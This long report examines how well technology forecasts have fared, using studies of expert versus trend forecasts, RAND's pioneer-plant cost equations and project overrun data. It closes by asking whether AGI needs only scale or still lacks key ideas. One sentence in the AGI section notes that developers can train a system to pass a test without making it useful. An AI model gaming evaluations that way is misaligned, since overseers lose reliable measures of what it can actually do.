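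The power of the EUV light source rose from 11 watts in 2011 to 55 watts in 2013. Extrapolating that growth would have predicted 250 watts in about 2015. The source reached 250 watts in 2017, so the forecast would have been two years too early, compared with four years for the industry's earlier target of 2013. However, two data points are far too few to trust, and a forecaster in 2011 would have had only one. Even a perfect forecast of the power would have been two years too early for the start of volume production, because other parts also had to be ready.

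Extrapolating production is riskier than extrapolating cost, and exponential growth in production has to slow as a technology's share of the market rises. Farmer and Lafond noted that if solar energy kept growing as it had, it would supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027, but they warned that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from a steady exponential. They contrasted this projection with an optimistic scenario from the International Energy Agency (IEA), in which solar panels supplied 16% of electricity by 2050. Solar supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, and a smaller share of all energy, so the extrapolated date was much too early. The IEA's date now looks too late.

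### Trends against experts

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, compared trend extrapolation with other methods for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Her team at the analysis firm Bryce Space and Technology collected 769 forecasts of at least ten years from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, and could verify 435 of them. They counted a forecast as a success if it missed the date of the event by no more than 30% of its horizon, so a ten-year forecast could be up to three years early or late. If the forecaster had given a range, they used that instead.

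Under this rule, the December 1942 committee's best estimate and Groves's April 1945 forecast of the atomic bomb would count as successes. The MAUD Committee's forecast, Intel's 2003 date for EUV and the CIA's last date for the Soviet bomb would count as failures.

The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each, and 12 extreme cases that Mullins excluded, all of them failures. A positive error means events came later than forecast.

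| Method | Forecasts | Success rate | Events that had happened | Average size of error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 78 | 49% | 67% | 5.4 years | +0.6 years |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 42% | 69% | 7.3 years | −0.4 years |
| Models | 107 | 38% | 59% | 5.0 years | −1.4 years |
| Scenarios and games | 128 | 31% | 50% | 6.7 years | −0.8 years |
| Expert opinion | 58 | 17% | 33% | 10.1 years | −6.3 years |

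Forecasts based on quantitative trends did best and those based on expert opinion did worst, and the gap between them is very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between quantitative trends and models was not statistically significant.

The table is much weaker evidence against experts than it appears. All but one of the 61 expert forecasts that Mullins verified came from a 1964 report by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation. Some were hard to interpret, such as a prediction that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had been in use since 1942. The trend forecasts came from three documents, and about half of those forecasts were United Nations projections of population, which changes slowly. Half of the successes came from one NASA report on space. Without it, the success rate for quantitative trends falls to about 37%, close to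 that for models. Mullins's comparison therefore doesn't separate the quality of the method from the difficulty of the subject.

Her results also do not support her general conclusion that every method beat a random guess, which would have succeeded 21% of the time. She tested only whether each method was clearly worse than guessing, and expert opinion was not clearly worse, though it succeeded only 17% of the time.

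She also reports that long-term forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, but this holds only for the 236 events that had happened. The other 187 forecasts, or 44%, had no date to compare, and counting them as too early would probably make early forecasts the majority. The experts' average error of −6.3 years makes them look too pessimistic, but it is similarly misleading because it excludes the two-thirds of their predicted events that had not happened.

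Mullins's firm, under an earlier name, had carried out two studies of technology forecasts, both for the US Defense Department. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) reports on the first, which checked about 300 forecasts against what happened. Of the nine attributes examined, only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) summarises the second, which checked 1,055. Forecasts based on numerical trends were again more accurate than those based on opinion, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than longer ones.

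According to New Space Economy, the Fye study also found that experts were better at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. This would fit the four technologies well. In 1942 most physicists were right that the bomb would work, though their dates varied by years. But the 2018 figures contradict the claim, since a smaller share of the experts' events had happened than for any other method in the table. That may be because the 1964 report asked about harder things.

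The forecast horizon had no effect in the 2018 study, where success rates were between 33% and 37% for forecasts of ten years, 11 to 20 years and more than 20 years. This is partly because the scoring rule allows longer forecasts a larger error in years. The study also included no forecasts of less than ten years, the range in which the earlier studies had found the best results.

### Other scores for experts

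In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) scored a 1967 list of 100 technical innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener considered "very likely" by the end of the century. A panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, meaning the innovations occurred before 2000. Mullins applied her stricter rule to 32 forecasts from the same book and counted 12 successes, or 38%. Both results show considerable overconfidence about events described as very likely.

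Accuracy on Albright's list varied widely between fields, and forecasts about computers and communication were the most accurate. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why from their data. New Space Economy suggests that such fields have better numerical records. If so, some of the successful experts may have been extrapolating trends without saying so.

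Forecasters who grade their own predictions report higher scores. Andy Hinesight, a futurist's blog, gives its author and colleagues a score of about 67%, and reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78%. These scores are not comparable with Albright's because each forecaster chose both the predictions and the standard for judging them.

Some independent scores are also favourable. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) assesses forecasts from the 1990s of the weapons that armies would have by 2020, and judges them quite accurate. Weapons programmes often last for decades, so some of these forecasters may have been describing projects that had already started. By contrast, *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* judges MIT Technology Review's technology predictions to have been poor. It suggests that the magazine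 probably focused too much on scientific advances, and that watching how new technologies become economically feasible might work better. That criticism applies directly to technologies already known to be possible.

Farmer and Lafond note that expert forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. The experts had an interest in the industry's success, and many shared the same information. The comparison is less clear for solar power costs. Some experts gave much narrower ranges than the trend method did, which is a sign of overconfidence, but another group's probabilities for 2030 were similar to the trend method's.

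Mullins cites an experiment by Robert Carbone and colleagues in which expert adjustments made quantitative forecasts less accurate. She also cites work by the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong, who found that experts do worse when they meet to agree on a forecast than when somebody averages their separate opinions. Conant's meeting with the heads of the rival bomb programmes in May 1942 fits this finding, since it produced the most optimistic American date of the war. The National Research Council recommended combining methods, which probably works best when the experts identify something the trend doesn't show, such as a missing part or a change in policy.

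### Forecasts that nobody could score

All these studies can score only forecasts that are clear enough to check. If vague forecasters are also less accurate, leaving them out makes forecasting look more accurate than it is.

In the 2018 study, Mullins's team excluded only eight of the 769 forecasts for vagueness, but they could not establish what had happened in more than 300 of the remaining 761 cases. Failures may be overrepresented among these, because it is often harder to prove that something did not happen than that it did. Of the 435 forecasts they verified, 152 (35%) succeeded. The success rate would be 20%, about the same as guessing, if every unverified forecast had failed, and 63% if every one had succeeded. The earlier study of 1,055 forecasts had the same problem, as it started with 2,279.

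Open Philanthropy also chose the documents, partly for their analytical rigour, so the sample probably represents better forecasters than usual.

Several of the forecasts that mattered most for the four technologies gave no date, so they could not have been included in such a sample. They include Crookes's forecast of nitrogen fixation, Oppenheimer's forecast of the Soviet bomb and, at least in Smyth's paraphrase, the American report of June 1942. That report was too vague to score, but it was enough to get the uranium and plutonium plants approved.

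## Comparing a project with earlier first-of-a-kind plants

The planners of a first factory have no past prices to extrapolate, but they can forecast from how earlier projects turned out, a method called reference-class forecasting. It has an advantage over an engineering schedule because the delays in earlier projects already include the effect of tasks their planners overlooked.

### How the method works

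The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg turned an idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky into a practical procedure. Flyvbjerg, in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, blames inaccurate forecasts on optimism bias, where planners sincerely expect too much, and strategic misrepresentation, where they shade their figures to get a project approved. His remedy has three steps:

1. Choose a class of comparable past projects.
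2. Compare each project's actual duration or cost with its original plan, and record the spread of the results.
3. Place the new project within that spread, and adjust its plan accordingly.

Forecasters compared Switzerland's planned nuclear waste store with 200 past projects. Half of these had overrun their schedules by 40% or less, and four-fifths by 104% or less. A planner who accepted an even chance of being late would therefore extend a ten-year schedule to 14 years, and one who accepted only a one-in-five chance would extend it to more than 20. These estimates apply only if the new project is as risky as the past ones.

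Both this method and Farmer and Lafond's error ranges for falling costs take "unknown unknowns" into account, because both draw on past surprises, including ones that nobody could have named beforehand. The claim, in slides published by Britain's National Infrastructure Commission, that this is the only method to do so is therefore too strong.

The method has been standard for British transport projects since 2004, according to the UK government's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*. Average cost overruns in Britain fell from 38% to 5% after its introduction. Part of that fall occurred because a higher estimate reduces the overrun even if the project costs the same. The fall is still good evidence that the forecasts improved, but not that the projects became cheaper.

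### RAND's study of pioneer plants

The closest published comparison for plants like Oppau or the Oak Ridge factories is *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981), a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The US Department of Energy commissioned it to learn how far it could trust estimates for synthetic fuels, such as oil made from coal or shale. The study uses confidential data from 34 firms on 44 chemical, oil and minerals plants in the United States and Canada. Most were pioneer plants, but a few were standard ones.

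The study compared 106 cost estimates for 40 of the plants with the final costs, after removing the effects of inflation, new regulations, strikes, bad weather and owners' decisions to change a plant's size or products.

| When the firm made the estimate | Usual expectation (share of actual cost) | Average result | Range within one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| During research | 60–140% | 49% | 27–72% |
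| Before the project was fully defined | 70–130% | 62% | 40–85% |
| Once the project was defined | 80–120% | 78% | 63–92% |
| During engineering | 90–110% | 83% | 71–95% |
| With engineering nearly complete | 95–105% | 93% | 85–101% |

The estimates were mostly too low, although firms had expected to guess too high as often as too low. Inflation, regulation and the other outside causes explained only about a quarter of the average shortfall. The Military Policy Committee's December 1942 estimate for the atomic bomb project was poor even by these standards, at only about 20% of the final cost.

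Merrow and colleagues then looked for characteristics that predicted the errors. Their equation, with rounded coefficients, is

estimate ÷ actual cost = 1.12 − 0.0030N − 0.021I − 0.011C + 0.0011L − 0.040D

- N is the percentage of the estimated cost that goes on technology never used commercially.
- I is how much trouble impurities caused during development, from 0 to 5.
- C is the number of linked process steps.
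- L is the percentage of three minor items, such as land, that the estimate includes.
- D is how poorly the firm has defined the project. It runs from 2, when the firm has studied the site and finished the engineering, to 8, when it has done neither.

If the process is still in research, the coefficient on D rises from 0.040 to 0.064. Consider a plant with six steps, half its cost in new technology, an impurity score of 4 and one of the three minor items included. If the process is still in research and D is 7, the equation predicts that the estimate will be 41% of the actual cost, so the plant will cost about 2.4 times the estimate. Once research is over and D has fallen to 2, the predicted share rises to 78%. The technology is still just as new to commercial use, but the firm now knows the plant's site and what the plant must contain.

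A plant that opens on time can still produce too little. In the second six months after start-up, the 43 plants with output data averaged 72% of their design capacity, and just over half missed the usual minimum goal of 85%. The nine plants with no process steps new to commercial use averaged 94%, and the others averaged 66%. Each new step cut output by about 10 percentage points. Plants that handled mainly solids produced about 18 points less than otherwise similar plants handling liquids or gases. Output was also lower when engineers had to calculate flows of heat and material from theory instead of using data from earlier plants, and when waste had been hard to handle.

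A step counted as "proven" in these equations only after commercial use. A successful pilot plant was not enough, so a process known to be possible can still receive the full penalty for being new.

One of the study's examples is a hypothetical plant that makes 50,000 barrels of oil a day from shale and costs $1.6 billion to build. To earn its owners a 15% return over 20 years, it has to sell its oil for just under $40 a barrel if it runs at 85% of capacity. At 50% it needs over $60, because most of its costs stay the same and it has fewer barrels to spread them over. If it runs at 30% for three years and at 90% from then on, it still needs over $50. (One passage gives the plant's size as 500,000 barrels a day, but the assumptions listed beside the calculation say 50,000.)

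The equations fit the sample very well, and the cost equation came within 15 percentage points of the actual figure for 94% of the estimates. But the researchers had over 400 items of data on each plant to choose from, and they tested the equations on the same plants they had used to build them, so errors for new plants would almost certainly be larger. Company engineers also scored the problems with impurities and waste after they knew how the plants had turned out, which may have influenced their scores. The study left out estimates that managers had ordered their staff to reduce, which were usually even less accurate than the ones they replaced.

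RAND produced no equation for predicting dates. On average, the plants it studied spent 25 months in research, 14 in project definition, 20 in engineering, 24 in construction and 7 in start-up, though construction usually began before engineering was finished. Research alone took anywhere from zero to 170 months. Several of the plants with the longest delays had owners who rushed the early stages, whereas the wartime projects that skipped steps roughly kept to their dates.

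A plant can take much longer to reach full output than to start up. Hess's *Review of Cost Improvement* concludes that innovative process plants typically need four or five years to fix basic performance problems. EUV lithography took about that long, or slightly longer, to go from the first production machine in 2013 to making chips in volume.

### Overruns on large projects

Flyvbjerg's database began with 258 projects and had grown to over 16,000 when CleanTechnica (2024) interviewed him. According to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget*, 91.5% of projects go over budget, over schedule or both, and fewer than 1% deliver the promised benefits on budget and on schedule.

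Nuclear power stations are among the worst performers. The first three rows below come from the National Infrastructure Commission's slides, and the last comes from Flyvbjerg's 2023 book *How Big Things Get Done*, as quoted in energyskeptic's *Why large projects fail*.

| Class | Cost overrun | Schedule overrun |
|---|---|---|
| Pressurised-water reactors, median | 47% | 40% |
| Pressurised-water reactors, mean | 95% | 61% |
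| Boiling-water reactors, mean | 179% | 63% |
| Nuclear power plants, mean | 120% | 65% |

Costs overran more than schedules, as they did in the Manhattan Project. The means are well above the medians because a few projects had extreme overruns. The median is the better guide to a typical project, but a government paying for many reactors should budget for the mean.

In some fields even the mean is unreliable. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, which compares 23 types of project, finds that cost overruns in information technology are so extreme that their theoretical mean is infinite. In practice, the average keeps jumping as researchers add projects, because sooner or later they add another project with an extreme overrun.

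Solar farms have the smallest average cost overrun in Flyvbjerg's book, at 1%, followed by power lines at 8% and wind farms at 13%. These figures don't show how often such projects finish late. Flyvbjerg attributes the small overruns to modularity, since builders of a solar farm repeat the same small job thousands of times. Most of the technologies with a scale constraint were more like reactors than solar farms, at least at first.

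Using these classes would have improved Intel's 2003 forecast for EUV, but the forecast would still have been years too early. Intel allowed about six years, until 2009. Adding the median delay for a pressurised-water reactor moves the date to 2011, and adding the mean delay for nuclear plants moves it to about 2013. The first companies reached volume production in 2019, and Intel did in 2023. Reactor builders can usually copy much of an earlier reactor, but in 2003 nobody had yet built an EUV machine that could work in a factory.

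### From invention to wide use

A forecaster without a project plan to correct can use the complete histories of other technologies. In *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take*, Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018) measured the time from invention to "widespread commercialisation" for 13 energy and consumer technologies. They usually dated invention to the first laboratory test, and counted a technology as widely commercialised when it reached 20% of its highest number in use or highest installed capacity, usually in one early market.

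| Technologies | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 32 years | 20–69 |
| Electricity generation (4) | 43 years | 39–55 |
| Products for new markets (4) | 35.5 years | 22–69 |
| Products replacing older ones (5) | 27 years | 20–32 |

The median wait before the first commercial sale or power station was 18 years, and waits ranged from 5 years to 37, with grid-connected solar panels taking the longest. Cars had the longest total, 69 years, partly because growth in American incomes and population kept raising the peak against which the study measured them.

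The endpoint also makes newer technologies look faster. If a technology is still spreading, its eventual peak is unknown, so Gross and colleagues used the current number instead. LED lights had not reached wide use by their definition in 2016, but Gross and colleagues recorded the 24 years that had passed as the full time LEDs took to reach it.

Most energy technologies in Charlie Wilson's data took several decades to grow from 10% to 90% of their final level, according to a summary by Gross and colleagues. Power stations may be slower than consumer goods because engineers need time to develop larger units and existing stations last for decades. *Time to get ready* (Bento, Wilson and Anadon, 2018) examines the "formative phase" before rapid growth. Nuclear power had an unusually short formative phase, which Gross and colleagues link to military demand during the Second World War.

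The energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool disputes the general view that such changes must be slow, citing French nuclear power among other fast cases. Arnulf Grubler, Wilson and their co-authors reply that most of his examples replaced an existing technology, had already been used elsewhere or offered buyers an obvious benefit. Their reply seems fair, but it also implies that a forecaster should not apply one median to every case.

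### Technologies that never arrived

Gross and colleagues deliberately left out failed technologies, and RAND's equation for output could use only plants that had opened. Figures like these show how long a project takes if it succeeds. A forecaster also needs the chance that it will succeed at all:

chance of arrival by a date = chance of ever arriving × chance of arriving by that date, if it ever does

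Firms had built only four of the ten energy plants in RAND's earlier review, and three of those four performed poorly. If a new plant has the same 40% chance of completion, and half of completed plants finish within eight years, it has a 20% chance of finishing within eight years. Counting only completed plants would give 50%. The chance could be higher than 20%, since firms might have built some of the other six plants after the review.

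The chip industry failed to adopt larger silicon wafers despite years of planning. A 450 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of the standard 300 mm wafer, so it would yield more than twice as many chips. In May 2008 Intel, Samsung and TSMC said they were aiming for a pilot line in 2012. By 2012 TSMC was planning volume production for 2018. By 2014 a consortium of five chipmakers in Albany, New York, had printed circuit patterns on 450 mm wafers, which showed that the idea could work.

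But equipment makers would have had to redesign almost every machine in a chip factory, and would have sold fewer of them, because each machine would process more silicon. Only a handful of chipmakers were big enough to buy the new machines. ASML paused its 450 mm work in late 2013 because demand was too uncertain, and the consortium wound down around the end of 2016. No chipmaker uses 450 mm wafers in production, so TSMC's date is already at least eight years too early.

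Synthetic fuels failed on a larger scale. In 1980 the US Congress set a goal of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 and created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to subsidise plants. In 1981 Merrow and colleagues wrote that the near-term prospects for a major increase in supply were "not good", and they were right. They also thought that a well-chosen set of pioneer plants could prove "a national blessing in the 1990s". But oil prices fell, and Congress abolished the corporation in the mid-1980s. RAND's equations covered problems within the plants but not the price of competing fuel.

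*An Analysis of the Cost, Schedule, and Performance of the Baseline SRC-I* (Hess, Hayashi and colleagues, 1983) applied the equations to a proposed plant for turning coal into cleaner fuels. The plant was never built, so the forecast cannot be scored. The oil company Unocal built a shale plant in Colorado, designed to produce 10,000 barrels a day. It finished construction in 1983 and closed the plant in 1991, after producing about 4.5 million barrels, equal to about 450 days at full capacity. That is a much smaller share of capacity than the 49% that the solids plants in RAND's sample averaged in their second six months.

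### Which projects are comparable?

The main objection to the method is that every project belongs to many classes, and the forecast depends on which one is chosen. In 2008 the obvious class for 450 mm wafers was earlier changes of wafer size. The industry had completed all of them, including the moves to 200 mm and 300 mm, so a forecast based on this class would have put the chance of success near 100%. Another reasonable class was the six main candidates to replace ordinary 193 nm lithography, of which only two, immersion and EUV, reached volume production.

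EUV shows the same problem with dates. Adding the medians from Gross and colleagues to 1986, the year of the first EUV images, gives 2013 for a product that replaces an older one, 2018 for all 13 technologies and 2029 for electricity generation. The overall median comes very close to the actual date of 2018–2019, but this is mostly luck, because none of the 13 is a machine for factories and the study measured wide use rather than the first production in quantity. Adding the same overall median of 32 years to Haber's 1909 demonstration gives 1941, when BASF had already been making ammonia in quantity for 27 years.

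A forecaster can use data from past plants to decide which characteristics should define the comparison group. Merrow and colleagues found that the type of chemical a plant made had no bearing on its output, while handling solids had a large effect, so grouping plants by product would have been a poor choice. But someone still has to decide which plants go into the sample. RAND chose its guidelines to make the sample resemble synthetic-fuel plants, and warned that predictions would be less certain for plants far from the sample average.

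Forecasters can also try several classes and report how much the answers differ. For Intel in 2003, adding nuclear delays gives dates between 2011 and 2013, and the energy histories give dates between 2013 and 2029. That range is too wide for planning a factory, but every date in it is later than Intel's own date of 2009, so it would at least have justified asking Intel for better evidence.

Promoters can also pick a class of projects that makes their own look cheap and quick. The British government limits this by publishing standard adjustments for transport projects, so the class is largely settled before anyone proposes a particular road or railway. This works because Britain has built many roads and railways. The first plant of its kind has no official class, and its promoters often know more about the possible comparisons than the people checking their figures.

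## Whether AI is a technology of this kind

The forecasting methods described so far work best when engineers know roughly what they have to build. If artificial intelligence (AI) mainly lacks chips, electricity and money, forecasters can treat it like enriched uranium in 1942. If it still lacks an important idea, it is more like atomic energy before the discovery of fission, and these methods suit it less well.

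The dispute is mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means a system that can do any intellectual work a person can do.

### The case that only scale remains

The argument for putting AGI in the same class as enriched uranium has three steps:

1. Human-level intelligence is physically possible, because human brains have it.
2. Engineers already know methods that improve with more computing power.
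3. What remains is therefore mostly a matter of chips, power, data and money.

Demis Hassabis, chief executive of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, agrees with much of this, though not the full conclusion. He told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that inventing a new theory of physics is rare "but it's possible with the human brain architecture". He also saw "plenty of headroom" in existing techniques, provided engineers kept refining them. In April 2026 he named computing power as the biggest bottleneck, according to a Chinese news report, *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (澎湃新闻, 2026).

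DeepMind researchers have made a bolder claim for scale, about what happens after AGI. *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (新智元, 2026) summarises a report in which Shane Legg, Marcus Hutter and others argue that growing computing power would produce superintelligence even if no single model ever became cleverer than a person, because a company could run so many copies. If it started with 1,000 and had ten times as many each year, it would have 100 million after five years. This calculation starts from an existing human-level system, so it cannot show that scale is enough to build one. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) also starts from AGI. It describes four routes onward, including a shift to a new technological paradigm, which more chips alone would not supply.

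### What a working brain proves

The first step is hard to dispute. The existence of brains shows that the goal is attainable, but not that training larger models will achieve it.

Physicists were once in a similar position with the Sun. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, recount that in 1920 the astrophysicist Arthur Eddington suggested that stars get their heat by fusing hydrogen into helium, and wondered whether people would one day do the same. A forecaster could have concluded, correctly, that atomic energy was possible and, wrongly, that hydrogen was the way to get it. Useful atomic energy came from splitting uranium, and more than a century later no power station runs on fusion.

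Physicists also misused nature as evidence that something was impossible. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, reassured a friend that if atomic disintegration were feasible "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". Otto Frisch reasoned in 1939 that uranium deposits could not exist if a chain reaction were possible. But a natural chain reaction had run in uranium deposits in Gabon about two billion years earlier, which nobody discovered until 1972.

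### Whether ideas are missing

In January 2026 Hassabis thought AGI would probably need "one or two more big breakthroughs". The main gap he named was continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience. A model can look something up while it works, but what it finds doesn't change the model itself, and he said nobody had solved this. He also wanted better memory and long-term planning. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, a post from December 2025, adds world models, which let a system predict how its surroundings will behave. But he was sure that today's large models would be a key component of AGI, and he rejected the view of the AI researcher Yann LeCun that they are a dead end.

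In 2025, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan described the same gap in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*. They imagined a far more competent version of o3, a model OpenAI had just released. This version could find any web page and run any program, but it still could not learn a new skill unless engineers retrained it.

Some of the evidence that AI lacks certain abilities has quickly gone out of date. Kapoor and Narayanan noted that nobody had released a useful agent for booking travel, but by late 2026 companies were selling agents that make purchases for their users. Hassabis said in January that solving any number of Erdős problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, would not amount to true invention. AI has since proved much more famous conjectures. Proving a conjecture is still different from thinking of a good one, so his distinction holds, but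 AI can now do more of what mathematicians do.

By October Hassabis expected AGI in two to three years, down from five to ten in January. One reason 澎湃新闻 gives is progress at his drug-discovery company, but the article mentions no solution to continual learning. If he still thinks a breakthrough is missing, he must expect someone to find it soon.

AI itself might find the missing idea. Self-improving AI is another of Genewein's routes from AGI to superintelligence, and automated research could also help before AGI. The lack of an idea would then become partly a constraint of scale, because a company could get more research done by buying more chips. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that this would remove every bottleneck. Some abilities may require data from people or the physical world, experiments use computing power, and researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas. They accept that they could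 be wrong. The outcome probably depends on whether many small experiments would reveal the missing ideas, which nobody can know before finding them.

### The lack of a clear finish

The builders of the atomic bomb could be certain whether it had worked. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AGI has no threshold that would make success as clear. They divide definitions of AGI into those based on a system's effects on the world, its internal workings and its behaviour in tests. OpenAI's 2018 definition requires AI to outperform people "at most economically valuable work". No laboratory can check this alone, because it depends partly on which jobs firms and governments let AI do. Developers can easily check a test score, but they can also train a system to pass the test without making it useful.

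People therefore disagree about whether AGI has already arrived. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, the economist Tyler Cowen considered o3 to be AGI in 2025. Kantrowitz reports that late that year OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wished everyone would agree that the AGI milestone had already passed. The journalist 程 (2026) remarked that October, in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, that a rival's AGI had arrived the month before. The same article gave Hassabis's estimate of two to three years. These people could agree on everything current models can do and still give different dates. Companies also have a financial interest in the answer, and Hassabis objected to AGI becoming a marketing term.

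Hassabis has proposed a stricter test. As 程 describes it, engineers would give an AI only the science known before 1901 and see whether it could work out, without hints, what Albert Einstein published in 1905. The result would be fairly clear, but the test would be awkward to run because the training data for today's models includes text about Einstein. Engineers would have to train a new model on far less text, and a failure might only mean that it had too little training data.

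Small changes in a question's wording also affect forecasts. In a 2017 survey, some AI researchers were asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave an even chance of this happening within 44 years. Others were asked when machines could do every occupation, and they gave an even chance within 121 years.

Gordin calls the date of the Soviet bomb "a much easier question" than the date of AGI. American forecasters had to consider only one adversary and one technology, whose details they already knew, yet most were wrong by years. Forecasters of AGI don't agree on what they are forecasting, and companies keep much of the relevant information secret, as governments did in the 1940s.

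### Rutherford, Szilard and Fermi

Writers who expect AGI to surprise people often cite the physicists who doubted atomic energy. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky used them to argue that a technology can seem decades away, even to the people who will build it, until shortly before it arrives. In his view, experts judge how far off a technology is by how hard the work feels with their current tools. Toby Ord used the same cases in *The Precipice* (2020) to warn against relying on confident dismissals by eminent scientists.

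Their best-known example is Rutherford's remark of September 1933 that anyone who expected to use atomic energy was "talking moonshine". But he limited the claim to what physicists could do "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". Two of his colleagues had recently split lithium atoms by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, but only about one proton in 100 million split an atom. If each proton carried one million electronvolts, the experimenters spent about six million times as much energy as they released.

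Rutherford was right about that method, much as Buckingham was right about a jet driven by a piston engine. Some physicists of the time treated atomic energy as a problem of scale. Ernest Lawrence, who built particle accelerators in California, called it "purely a matter of marksmanship", though he was unsure of success. Accelerators never became a source of power. Rutherford also came closer than Buckingham to identifying what would change the result. In 1936 he said that slow neutrons opened new possibilities if somebody could produce them in large numbers using little energy. Uranium fission releases neutrons, which physicists could slow down.

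Badash and colleagues found no agreement among experts about atomic energy before 1939. In 1922 the Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky called it inevitable but said it might take a century. Two years later the biologist J. B. S. Haldane expected it to come after travel to the Moon, but the atomic bomb came 24 years before the first Moon landing. In 1936, less than three years before chemists discovered fission, Niels Bohr thought the goal was becoming more remote as physicists learned more.

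Leo Szilard came closest to the truth. He realised that a chain reaction would sustain itself if an atom absorbed one neutron and released two, and he applied for a patent in 1934. But he hoped to use beryllium, and later indium, and neither worked. In the last days of 1938, just after Hahn discovered fission, Szilard asked the British Admiralty to withdraw the secret patent it held for him. About a month later he heard about fission and cabled London to ignore his letter.

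Fission, unlike the Higgs boson, was discovered without physicists having predicted it. Pearson (2015), in *On the belated discovery of fission*, calls it "totally unexpected". That is slightly too strong because, as Ord notes, the chemist Ida Noddack suggested in 1934 that uranium might be breaking apart. She offered no proof and had little influence. Automated research might help most in cases like hers, where nobody has tested a correct idea that is already published.

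Atomic energy was not yet known to be possible when Rutherford spoke. His mistake, if it was one, is therefore evidence about how well experts foresee discoveries, but only weak evidence about how well they forecast a technology that is known to be possible and depends on industrial scale.

*Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020) questions the cases on other grounds. It is a reply to Ord and Yudkowsky by a researcher who worked with the group Convergence Analysis. Ord writes in his main text that Szilard discovered the chain reaction "the very next morning" after Rutherford's remark, but in a footnote he says that the remark provoked Szilard into looking for one and that historians dispute the timing. A commenter objected that a dismissal that backfires is an even worse guide to the future. The objection is not a good one, because Szilard did not prove Rutherford wrong the next day.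 His idea produced no energy until chemists whom Rutherford had not provoked found fission five years later.

The reply also raises the possibility that Rutherford was hiding what he believed, to keep attention away from a potential weapon. There is a little support for this. Around 1930 he privately told Maurice Hankey, a senior defence official, that nuclear research might one day matter to Britain's defence, though Badash and colleagues think this could equally have been idle talk.

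Fermi's case is closer to a technology with a scale constraint, because he was speaking after the discovery of fission. In 1939 he called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", and when somebody asked what he meant, he said ten per cent. In December 1942 he ran the first reactor. According to the reply, this outcome does not clearly make his forecast wrong. The forecast's Brier score is a poor 0.81, but that is the score for only one forecast. Most listeners would have taken "remote" to mean much less than ten per cent, which is a good reason to ask experts for numbers.

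Around 1 February 1939, Fermi answered Szilard's proposal to keep fission research secret with "Nuts!" because he thought a chain reaction too unlikely. By March, experiments had shown that fission releases neutrons, and he agreed to delay publication. Yudkowsky accurately presents the early doubt as a forecast made three years before the reactor, but Fermi held it for only a few weeks. Still, his doubt shows how much a forecast can depend on a measurement that nobody has made yet.

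Ord and Yudkowsky probably chose these cases because the cases supported their point. If so, according to the reply, the cases cannot show how often experts are wrong, because a motivated reader could find a few such failures even if experts were right 99% of the time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, answered in a comment that selected cases are still evidence if the list they come from is short. If there have been only 100 important technologies, and aircraft and nuclear weapons both took nearly everyone by surprise, then at least 2% of important technologies have done so. That rate would justify preparing for a surprise, though not expecting one.

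The selection also leaves out forecasts that were too early. The people who hoped to build a technology often made such forecasts once experts had accepted the principle, as the MAUD Committee, the British jet planners and EUV's backers did. Someone who thinks AGI now needs only scale should therefore expect its builders' dates to slip, and should not cite Rutherford to argue that it will come sooner than they say.

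### How each view changes the choice of method

If scale is the main constraint, forecasters can estimate the supply of chips and power, extend measured trends in AI's abilities, and ask the companies for their schedules. They should then allow for the delays usual in first-of-a-kind projects. This approach seems reasonable for tasks that current models already do in part, such as longer software projects, because there is no longer any doubt that AI can do them in principle. It is less reasonable for AGI as Hassabis defines it, while experts still disagree about whether the known methods are enough.

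If a technology still requires a new idea, a supply forecast gives only the earliest likely date. Suppose the necessary computers will be ready in five years, and researchers have a 10% chance each year of finding the idea. The chance that they find it within five years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, so the forecast of five years would more likely than not be too early. The 10% cannot be estimated from past output or prices. Forecasters would have to rely on expert judgement or the history of similar discoveries, and state the result as a wide range.

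People who expect AI to supply the ideas have to forecast when it will be able to do research and how much faster research will then go. Trends in computing power are relevant to both forecasts, but a small error in the estimated speed-up could change the predicted date by years.

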